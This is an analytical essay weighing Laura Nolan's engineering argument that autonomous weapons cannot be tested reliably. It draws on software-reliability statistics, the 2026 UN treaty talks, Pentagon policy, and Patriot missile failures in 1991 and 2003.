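# Laura Nolan's argument that autonomous weapons cannot be tested or made reliable

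## What Nolan argues and what she wants banned

Laura Nolan is an Irish software engineer who left Google in 2018 over its work for the US military and has since campaigned for international rules on autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Nolan shares the common moral and legal objections to such weapons, but she also argues, as an engineer, that their software cannot be tested well enough for anyone to trust it, and that fatal accidents will follow. Governments have discussed for years at the United Nations whether to restrict autonomous weapons by treaty, and in November 2026 they put off the decision again.

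### From Google to Geneva

In her June 2020 slides, *Why we must ban autonomous weapons*, Nolan describes herself as a specialist in the reliability of distributed systems, which are services that run across many computers. When she gave evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), she was a site reliability engineer at Stanza Systems. Site reliability engineers keep large software systems running and learn from failures, so they routinely deal with faults that testing missed.

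Her quarrel with Google was over Project Maven, which Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up in April 2017 to speed the Pentagon's use of machine learning. The project's first task was to develop software that could extract intelligence from drone video, and Google took a contract to supply some of the technology. By Nolan's account in the 2019 Irish Times article *'Killer robots' are not science fiction*, the company asked her to help with a long and expensive change to its infrastructure. When she asked what the change was for, she learned that it would support a later version of Maven, and probably also a bid for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

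She objected inside the company. In early 2018 word of the project spread among the staff, and more than 3,000 signed a protest letter, according to The Irish Times' *Rise of the killer robots*, an early 2020 interview with Nolan. Google promised not to renew the contract, but Nolan was not satisfied. She believed the existing work would continue until March 2019, and she noticed that Google's new ethical principles made an exception for surveillance. She also doubted that anyone who maintains shared infrastructure at a big cloud company can be sure their work doesn't help its military customers. She resigned in 2018.

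Nolan calls Maven primarily a surveillance project, and it was not itself an autonomous weapon. She told the Lords that she had built many systems she considers autonomous but no weapons, so her expertise is in how complicated software fails rather than in how armed forces test what they buy. After leaving Google she began working with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and joined one of its members, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Her first activity with the campaign was attending the UN weapons talks in Geneva.

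### Autonomy without AI

The government experts at those talks describe an autonomous weapon much as Nolan does. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) defines it in a draft, *Rolling text* (2025), as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The version the group adopted in September 2026 excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). A missile that someone aims at a particular building falls outside the definition, even if it has advanced guidance.

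Nolan thinks a policy on autonomous weapons should not depend on whether they use artificial intelligence. She gave the Lords two reasons. First, the term "AI" has no stable meaning. Techniques that counted as AI when she was an undergraduate are now routine, so a policy based on the word would need constant revision. Second, and more important, the problems start with autonomy, even without machine learning. When the committee's chairman offered the anti-personnel mine as an example of autonomy without AI, she agreed and added the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that loiters in the air until it finds a radar signal to strike.

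She illustrated the point to the committee with a story she had heard from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two navy pilots held an exercise while flying to another base. One selected the tube that held a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system on the aircraft detected that the tube was blocked, switched to another, and launched a live missile. The account is second-hand, and the system chose a launch tube rather than a target. It is still a good example, because the system worked as designed and had no way to detect that this was an exercise.

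Nolan thinks AI makes these problems worse but is not their root cause. Opponents can fool object-recognition software, and the software cannot produce reasons for its output that a human could check.

### The premises

Nolan has made her case piecemeal, in interviews, an essay, slides and parliamentary evidence. Put in order, its premises are these:

1. Software has faults, and testing cannot find them all. Nolan, in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, an undated essay for the campaign, traces this to state: everything a program has stored at a given moment, which affects what it does next. Each new variable multiplies the number of possible states, while engineers mostly test programs that they have just started, when the state is simple and known. She made the same point to the Lords on 29 June 2023.

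2. War is varied, and the enemy cheats. Her slides of June 2020 describe very complex systems at work in very complex environments. In the essay she adds that AI does badly when people set out to fool it, or when its surroundings differ from those of its training, and that an attacker who hacked an autonomous weapon might change its behaviour without anyone noticing at first, since nobody is directly controlling it.

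3. Nobody can order up a war to test a weapon in. She said this to The Irish Times in early 2020. In 2023 she told the Lords that the combat data needed to build such weapons hardly exist, and that they will be hard to collect because combat is, happily, rare.

4. Parts that work separately can behave unpredictably together. In 2019 she told The Irish Times that systems with many interacting parts and feedback loops can be very unstable, and pointed to the sudden market crashes that trading programs set off among themselves.

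5. The errors kill. In the 2020 interview she listed what she expected to see: dead civilians, soldiers killed by their own side, and damage to civilian installations, possibly even nuclear plants.

Nolan concludes from these points that accidents are "almost certain" and that a human must be actively involved in choosing the target and deciding to strike.

Nolan's argument depends mostly on its second and third premises. The first is true of every large program, including those people already trust with their lives, and Nolan acknowledges that engineers have methods for building safety-critical software. She objects that research on safety-critical systems that are also autonomous has barely begun and may never succeed. Engineers can often tolerate undiscovered faults if they confine a system to situations they know, or let it build up a long service record before they rely on it. Confining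 a system to known situations is hard in war because the enemy looks for situations the designers missed, and a service record builds up slowly because there is so little war.

Even if all of Nolan's premises are true, they show only that accidents will happen, not that they will happen more often than when people make the decisions. Members of the Lords committee noticed this gap. Lord Houghton said that some people expect the benefits of AI eventually to equal or exceed its risks, given how badly human beings have often used lethal force, and Lord Sarfraz said that he had himself recently mistaken a dog for a cat. Nolan replied that autonomy always adds risk, and that armed forces should accept the risk only where it gives them something they cannot get otherwise. A commander facing a column of tanks, for instance, would usually rather wait until it entered a ravine than let a machine choose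 when to attack. This is sensible advice about when to use such weapons, but she did not answer that people make fewer mistakes, so the comparison with human soldiers remains open.

Two of Nolan's other arguments would hold even for a weapon with no faults. One is the moral argument that a machine has no appreciation of what it is to take a life. The other concerns proportionality, the legal rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Nolan told the Lords that a weapon in the field cannot apply this rule, because the value of an attack depends on the wider strategy, which only the commander knows. But a commander who has sent out an autonomous weapon has difficulty forecasting the damage, as the rule requires, because the commander no longer controls exactly where, when or what the weapon will attack.

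Nolan wants people to be engaged in the work of targeting throughout, not merely present. A person who only clicks to approve each strike might add very little, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence. Nolan told the committee that she had put a bug into her own code the week before by accepting a change from a bad ChatGPT review. People are also bad at supervising machines that are nearly always right, because the work is so dull that their attention drifts.

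### From a ban to limits

Nolan ends her essay by calling for a treaty to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons, which she describes as those that can strike without a direct human decision to attack. In 2019 she also told The Irish Times that she hoped for a pre-emptive ban and wanted Ireland's defence forces to commit to not using such weapons. Taken literally, her description would extend the ban to some weapons that navies and armies have had for decades, such as the guns that defend a ship by firing at incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react.

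In June 2023 Lord Hamilton asked Nolan whether the campaign wanted Britain to give up all its autonomous weapons. She said no, it was not asking anybody to get rid of missile defence or systems that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. She said it wanted a legally binding instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, and that the main question was whether they should be able to target human beings, which she called "very dangerous and problematic". Elsewhere in her evidence she welcomed limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area, and against what types of target. She also wanted policy to consider whether a weapon would be used in a city or on a battlefield away from civilians, and whether it had been well tested in conditions like those in which it would fight.

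This mostly states the view she already held more exactly. In early 2020 she had said that nobody needs autonomy to send a missile at a building, and that the whole point of these weapons is to hunt people and things that move, so she seems to have had the same machines in mind all along. But her formal demand narrowed from a ban on developing a whole class of weapons to regulation of that class, with the targeting of people as the chief concern. It is hard to tell how far the change was her own, because in 2023 she was explaining the campaign's policy and said "we".

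The exception for missile defence also narrows her argument. The software in those systems has state and undiscovered faults like any other, so if the systems are acceptable, faults that slip past testing cannot be enough to condemn a weapon. Her case has to rest on the conditions of use, meaning the range and frequency of situations that a system encounters in service. Nolan's defence of the exception fits this. She told the Lords that missile-defence crews are usually beside the weapon and "can look out the window", whereas a weapon that roams about choosing its own targets faces far more complexity with nobody there to see. "Autonomous weapons cannot be tested" is therefore too broad a summary of her position by 2023. A closer summary is that nobody can adequately test the mobile ones, least of all those that hunt people.

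### The treaty she has not got

The campaign has pursued its treaty mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an agreement among 128 states with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Nolan's model for the treaty is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can stop a proposal. In early 2020 Nolan told The Irish Times that a few states, Russia in particular, were obstructing the effort.

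In 2023 the member states told their expert group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026, its chairman told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Several of them resemble what Nolan had asked for three years earlier. According to 日本時事新聞, they include limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and steps against automation bias. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that they lack a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a ban on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The first ban is Nolan's main concern, and her argument about testing would most directly support the second.

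The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Less than three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to urge negotiations, and five, including the United States and Russia, had voted against. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States argued for a non-binding document, which states could revise as the technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also disputed the need for new law, arguing that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown further legal limits were necessary.

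Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft on screen still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted version on the UN disarmament office's website, also found no mention of negotiation. The delegates amended that version orally as they adopted it, so the definitive wording is that of the official edition, CCW/CONF.VII/11.

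CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the result a watered-down agreement, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The agreement does go further than the 2023 decision, because the experts must now write the instrument itself, not just list its elements. They meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and in 2028 they are to recommend, again by consensus, whether the member states should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

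## What software testing can and cannot show

### States that no test visits

A simple calculation illustrates Nolan's first premise. Suppose a program stores 30 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the radar is on, whether the last message arrived, and whether the operator has confirmed the map. Each fact doubles the number of possible combinations, so 30 facts give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion states. A computer running a thousand tests a second would take about twelve days to test them all. With ten more facts, it would take nearly 35 years, and a single ordinary whole number in a computer's memory takes up as much space as 32 such facts.

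Engineers don't try to test every state, since many can never occur and most of the rest lead to the same behaviour. The difficulty is knowing which states lead to different behaviour. An engineer who sees a bridge hold 40 tonnes learns that it will also hold 20, but a successful software test doesn't support the same kind of inference. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than from too much of some stress that a tester could increase.

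Work by two NASA researchers supports Nolan's complaint about testing from a fresh start. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) note that a design flaw can corrupt a program's stored state and affect its outputs only later. If the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers would have to put the system into a random state typical of one moment, test it there, and repeat this for every moment of interest. For example, a weapon that has circled for six hours and twice lost its satellite signal is no longer in the state it was in when it left the workshop.

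### What a clean record proves

Testers cannot cover every situation, so they estimate the failure rate from a sample of trials. Let p be the chance that a single trial ends in a wrongful attack. If the trials are independent, the chance of no wrongful attacks in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level, which is about 3/n when p is small. So 300 trials without a wrongful attack show a failure rate below about one in 100. To show a rate below one in 10,000, an armed force needs about 30,000 such trials, which would take more than eight years at ten live flights a day. If one trial does end in a wrongful attack, the force needs about 47,000 trials in total.

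Testing the most critical civil systems to the reliability they need would take far too long. Butler and Finelli took a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, and calculated that testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years, on average, for the first failure. Finding and repairing faults during testing hardly helps. Extrapolating from one experimental program, they found that 23 faults would have to be removed, and that the last would take some 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing.

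Engineers once hoped to get around the limits of testing by having separate teams write versions of the same program and having the versions vote on the output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, whose missile story Nolan retold to the Lords, tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

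These figures are easy to misapply to weapons. Missiles don't have to run for a billion hours without a fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces trade safety from their own faults against safety from the enemy. Systems that make fewer decisions also need less testing, and a weapon chooses targets comparatively rarely, whereas an autopilot may process ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli show that even their one-in-a-billion target would take only 16 days to check in a system that received one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real systems are like that, but a limit of one wrongful attack in 10,000 is far less demanding. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s treated the same figure, one failure in 10,000 demands, as the best that anyone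 could assume of safety-critical software. Checking a weapon against that limit with 30,000 trials would be a lot of work, but a rich country could do it if the trials resembled the war.

### Why war is hard to sample

The 3/n rule requires trials that match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. Suppose a hypothetical weapon completes 30,000 trials without a wrongful attack, but none of the trials included lorries full of refugees. In the war, such lorries make up one encounter in 100, and the weapon attacks half of them. Its true rate of wrongful attacks is then at least one in 200, which is 50 times the limit that the trials seemed to establish.

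Makers of driverless cars can test them on the roads where they will later drive, but a weapon's designers may not know the country, the season, the enemy's vehicles or how frightened civilians will behave. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) adds that testers of such systems cannot tell what percentage of the possible outputs they have seen. The trials are also unlikely to be independent of one another. Testers learn much less from thousands of runs over the same desert range, in the same light and against the same target vehicles, than they would from the same number of runs in varied conditions.

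Testing is even harder when there is an enemy, who can change the failure rate that trials are meant to estimate. The ICRC describes research in which a few small stickers made an image-recognition system of the kind used in driverless cars read a stop sign as a speed limit. Most people on a city street don't want to fool a car, but in war the user of a weapon must assume that the enemy is always trying to fool it. If some pattern fools the weapon once in a million ordinary encounters, 30,000 random trials will probably not reveal it, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every roof. The enemy usually wants the weapon to miss, and a miss is not a wrongful attack. But civilians are endangered when soldiers travel in civilian cars and the designers loosen the target description to catch them, or when a decoy draws fire towards a residential street.

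Testers also need to know the right answer. Someone can usually establish whether an object was a tank, but two conscientious commanders with the same information may disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. If the experts who mark the trials disagreed on one case in 20, nobody could use their marks to demonstrate an error rate of one in 10,000, however many trials they ran, because the disagreements would far outnumber the errors. Checking would also be slow. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it, and here each check would need a panel of officers and lawyers. The panel would have to know the wider strategy too, because, as Nolan told the Lords, the value of an attack depends on it.

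This last obstacle applies only to a weapon that has to judge proportionality itself. If the commander makes that judgement before launch and the weapon only has to recognise objects, testers can check whether it recognises them correctly. The commander's judgement must then cover everything the weapon might encounter after launch.

### Changing the system after the test

A test result applies only to the version tested. In 2020 the US Army held a three-week exercise called Project Convergence to try out an AI-enabled "kill web", a network that connects target-finding software to weapons. The Army boasted that the network could detect a target and fire within 20 seconds. Nolan, in *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems*, was more struck by two remarks in the published accounts. The first was praise for an interface that got a new pod working on a drone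 "without laborious technical integration or time-consuming safety recertifications". The second was an admission that the network "was not fielded to do the things we're doing". She contrasted both with one of the AI principles that the Defense Innovation Board had drawn up for the Pentagon, under which the military should give each AI system an explicit domain of use and test it within that domain throughout its life.

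Project Convergence is weak evidence about how the Army would treat a finished autonomous weapon, because an exercise is the proper place to try odd combinations of equipment, and Nolan concedes that a person still made the decision to fire. But she is right about the principle. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the damage. They add that only a long run without failure restores confidence in the repaired program, which strictly means starting the 30,000 trials again.

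This fits badly with AI, which needs frequent retraining. ICRAC, the robot arms control committee to which Nolan belongs, warns in its *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) that each substantial update may compromise vital parts of a system and so require fresh verification. If testing takes a year and the enemy changes tactics every month, an armed force would have to choose between an outdated weapon and one that nobody has properly tested.

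### Ways to narrow the gap

Armed forces can limit the conditions in which an autonomous weapon has to work. The ICRC, which wants legal limits on these weapons, accepts that restricting the task, the surroundings, the area and the time makes the results more predictable. The air and the deep sea are simpler than a street, which is one reason engineers find it much easier to make a dependable autopilot than a dependable driverless car. A ship's missile-defence gun meets few kinds of situation, so testers can sample most of them. Armed forces have mostly used autonomy under such restrictions. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 49 existing weapons within the ICRC's definition. According to the ICRC, such weapons generally attacked objects rather than people, and the vast majority did not move about.

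The restrictions have to cover the people nearby as well as the machine. The ICRC observes that an anti-personnel mine can be extremely reliable because it goes off whenever enough weight presses on it. Such a mine would pass any test of its mechanism, but the soldier who laid it does not know who will step on it.

Simulation addresses the problem of numbers, because a simulator can run thousands of engagements overnight without harming anyone. It can also start each one in the middle of a mission, from any stored state the tester chooses, which largely answers Nolan's point about fresh starts. It does much less about conditions of use, because the people who build the simulator have to know which situations are critical and how to reproduce them. The ICRC says simulations generally cannot replicate the real world even for simple tasks, and that checking the simulator can itself become an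 endless job. Simulation is therefore very good at finding faults but much worse at measuring how often a weapon will fail in a place nobody has modelled. An error in the model, such as a wrong assumption about how smoke scatters a laser, is repeated in every run.

In formal verification, engineers write down mathematically what a program must do and then prove that it does so in every state, including the billions that no test would reach. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of proving that a system will produce a certain output only if two of its modules agree. Designers of a weapon might similarly prove that its software never orders an attack outside a set area or after a set time, provided its position and clock readings are correct. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, caution that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system for them from the start.

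But a proof concerns a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini thought better techniques would greatly reduce mistakes in proofs, but that this mismatch with reality would remain. The problem is severe for target recognition, because nobody can define a civilian in terms of pixels. ICRAC told the UN meeting that methods for verifying and validating AI systems do not yet exist. That claim is too sweeping if it includes the limits that designers can put around the AI, but it is about right for the part that decides who is a combatant.

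Another option is to field a weapon in stages. Designers make small changes to a product with a good record and leave each version in service long enough to build its own. The most cautious form would run the autonomous mode silently during real operations, with the software recording what it would have attacked while people made all the decisions. This would test the software in a real war without its mistakes hurting anyone. It is probably the best answer to Nolan's claim that nobody can arrange a war for testing, at least for a country that is already fighting one. Someone would still have to find out afterwards what each target had been, and the enemy would not yet be adapting to the machine, because it would never have fired.

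Rare faults would still remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. With 5,000 copies in continuous use, each of those faults would appear somewhere about once a year. Using a system on a large scale does uncover faults that testing missed, but if the system is a weapon, someone may die when a fault appears.

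### What the Pentagon requires

On paper, American policy accepts much of this. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires verification and testing rigorous and realistic enough to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects are exempt from these approvals, which is close to the exception Nolan made for missile defence. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said when it came out (Breaking Defense, 2023).

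The directive also addresses the problem Nolan saw in Project Convergence. The officials must review a new version again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to put it outside the earlier approval. The word "substantially" is a weakness, because a tiny change to software can have large effects. The policy also sets no number for "sufficient confidence". The Department of Defense has a senior official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so an outsider cannot tell from the policy whether a weapon needs 300 failure-free trials or 30,000.

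This text may no longer be in force. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but the pressure is towards speed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date by which a new Autonomous Warfare Command should be able to begin operating.

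Anthropic, the supplier that makes the Claude AI models, tried to set a limit that the directive lacks. It refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions.

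### From untested to unfit

Nolan's conclusion that accidents are "almost certain" is true, but it is true of any fallible system that is used often enough. A weapon that attacks wrongly once in 10,000 attacks will do so about ten times in 100,000, and its chance of completing them all without an accident is about one in 22,000. The same arithmetic applies to rifles and pilots, and even to airliners. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical system that fails once in a billion hours has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

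To conclude that a weapon is too unreliable to use, Nolan needs a maximum acceptable rate of wrongful attacks that is lower than the lowest rate testing can rule out in the conditions where the weapon will fight. She also needs to show that proofs, restrictions and experience in service cannot provide the missing assurance. Even then, the weapon's actual failure rate might be low, so she needs a further rule that armed forces must not use a weapon whose failure rate they cannot show to be acceptably low.

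Civil aviation does not follow that rule. The certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote stated that no available method gave trustworthy failure probabilities for software, so it set no numerical requirement, and regulators asked for good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, was still asking what regulators should do when expensive analyses that predict very rare accidents so often prove wrong. Yet Littlewood and Strigini also acknowledge that some products containing complex software have proved extremely reliable in use. Airlines can learn from use because each flight is much like the last and no adversary is changing the conditions to bring the aircraft down. Neither is true for a weapon that hunts people in a city, so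 Nolan's rule is much more reasonable there than it would be for a gun on a ship.

The comparison with human error, which members of the Lords committee raised, would also set an easier standard than perfection. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine may reduce the risk if the human activity is known to be error-prone. Testing to this standard would take far fewer trials. If soldiers attacked the wrong target in one engagement out of 100, about 300 representative trials without such an error would be enough to show that a weapon was no worse.

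That is the most serious objection to Nolan's argument, and it makes the demand for 30,000 trials look arbitrary. Representative trials are still needed, however, and an armed force must also measure how often its own soldiers err in the same conditions. It must then compare the machine with what would happen without it, which is sometimes a tired soldier shooting at the same car but, in Nolan's example of the tanks and the ravine, is a commander who waits.

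## How automated systems have performed in use

### The clock at Dhahran

One fatal example of accumulated state involved the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an incoming Scud ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a clock error that grew for as long as the battery's computer stayed on, which by then was more than 100 hours.

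To track a Scud, the computer predicted the area where the missile would appear next, and the radar ignored everything outside it. The prediction depended on the time since the computer had started. The computer counted this time in tenths of a second, then converted it to seconds with a precision of 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about one part in a million. After an hour, the clock was wrong by 0.0034 seconds and the search area was 7 metres out of place. After 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, enough for the radar to miss the Scud, and after 100 hours it was 687 metres.

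Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and they expected crews to move it every few hours. In Saudi Arabia, crews left it running in one place and used it against missiles flying at 3,750 miles an hour. The search area shifted further the longer the system ran and the faster the target flew, so a fault that would have been negligible under the expected conditions became deadly.

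Dhahran is still poor evidence that nobody can test for such faults, because one long run would have exposed this one. The Army carried out an endurance test afterwards. Israeli crews had already found the problem, and on 11 February the Patriot project office received their data, which showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials there knew that the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%, but they did not calculate that it would reach this after about 20 hours, because they assumed that no crew ran the system for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

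The Israelis had the data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against it because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Faults that testers missed can be found in the field only if somebody is keeping records.

### Two aircraft in 2003

The Patriot at Dhahran failed to fire, whereas Nolan mostly fears weapons that fire at the wrong thing. She told the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that even the limited autonomy of existing weapons had led to effects that were hard to predict, as in the "well-known Patriot friendly-fire incidents from the Gulf War". Those incidents happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) mentions only close calls in 1991. Nolan probably had the right events in mind, because Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on the Patriot for the Army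 in the 1970s, calls the 2003 campaign the Second Gulf War.

The first incident happened shortly before three in the morning, Kuwaiti time, on 23 March 2003. A British Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

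US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules, and blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. But the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists seven other contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and matched to the threat from Iraq. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters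 only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, but a person still decided to fire.

On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile. Because the reports agreed, everyone became "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches.

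Hawley describes the last step differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired. When a missile track appeared, which turned out to be caused by electromagnetic interference, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found White's jet.

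The two accounts conflict over whether anyone meant to launch. Hawley led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootings, and his account explains why the crews saw a missile, which the official summary does not. In the official version, the crews gave too much weight to agreement between two batteries of the same design, whose readings were hardly independent. If Hawley is right, the safeguard that commanders added after the first accident helped cause the second.

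The Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reports that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two wrongful shootings amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, which would satisfy a limit of one in 10,000. Sorties are a crude measure, since one aircraft might pass several batteries and another none, but the board thought Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and the rate per observation would be lower still.

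Yet two of the Patriots' eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Real targets were so rare that even a tiny error rate among everything the radars detected meant that errors made up a large share of the shots. A weapon used to find a few fighters in a city full of civilians would have the same problem. If an armed force reported only how rarely the weapon misidentified a civilian as a fighter, the weapon could look excellent even if a large share of the people it killed were civilians.

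### The person at the console

People were supervising the Patriots in both accidents, so a human supervisor does not by itself make a weapon safe. Nolan attributes this to people being bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. In an email that Hawley quotes, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can expect this of them. People who seldom control a system by hand are slower to notice a problem and slower to take over once they do.

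But boredom explains little about the loss of the Tornado, because the crew noticed the alarm and checked it. They lacked time and any source of information independent of the system. The British inquiry found that the Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Psychologists usually treat automation bias as a weakness that people bring to the job, but in this case the Army had instilled it through training.

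Better training should therefore help. Hawley reports that the Army now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications but has not made the training much longer. He also reports that when events did not follow the script in tests of newer Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

The Tornado case also weakens one of Nolan's own arguments. She accepts missile defence partly because its crews can look out of the window. The Patriot crew were beside their weapon, but they could hardly have identified an aircraft nearly 18,000 feet up at night by looking. Narrower target criteria and a working link to headquarters would have helped them much more. Her exception for missile defence is easier to defend where the system meets few kinds of object, but in 2003 many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft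 as well as more control for operators.

More human control can make a system too slow to be useful. After the second shooting the Air Force, which had authority over the batteries, forbade them to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order made the Patriot effectively useless for the rest of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. He still favours a high degree of automation against mass missile attacks, which would overwhelm human operators, and warns that crews can trust a machine too little as well as too much.

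Supervision can also fail when the person is fully engaged. In Nolan's story of the two navy pilots, nobody was bored or left the decision to a computer. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives Leveson's own version, which differs in some details. The pilot made a sound decision to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as instructed in a planned test. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software selected a live missile in a better position. Apparently nobody knew that it could do this.

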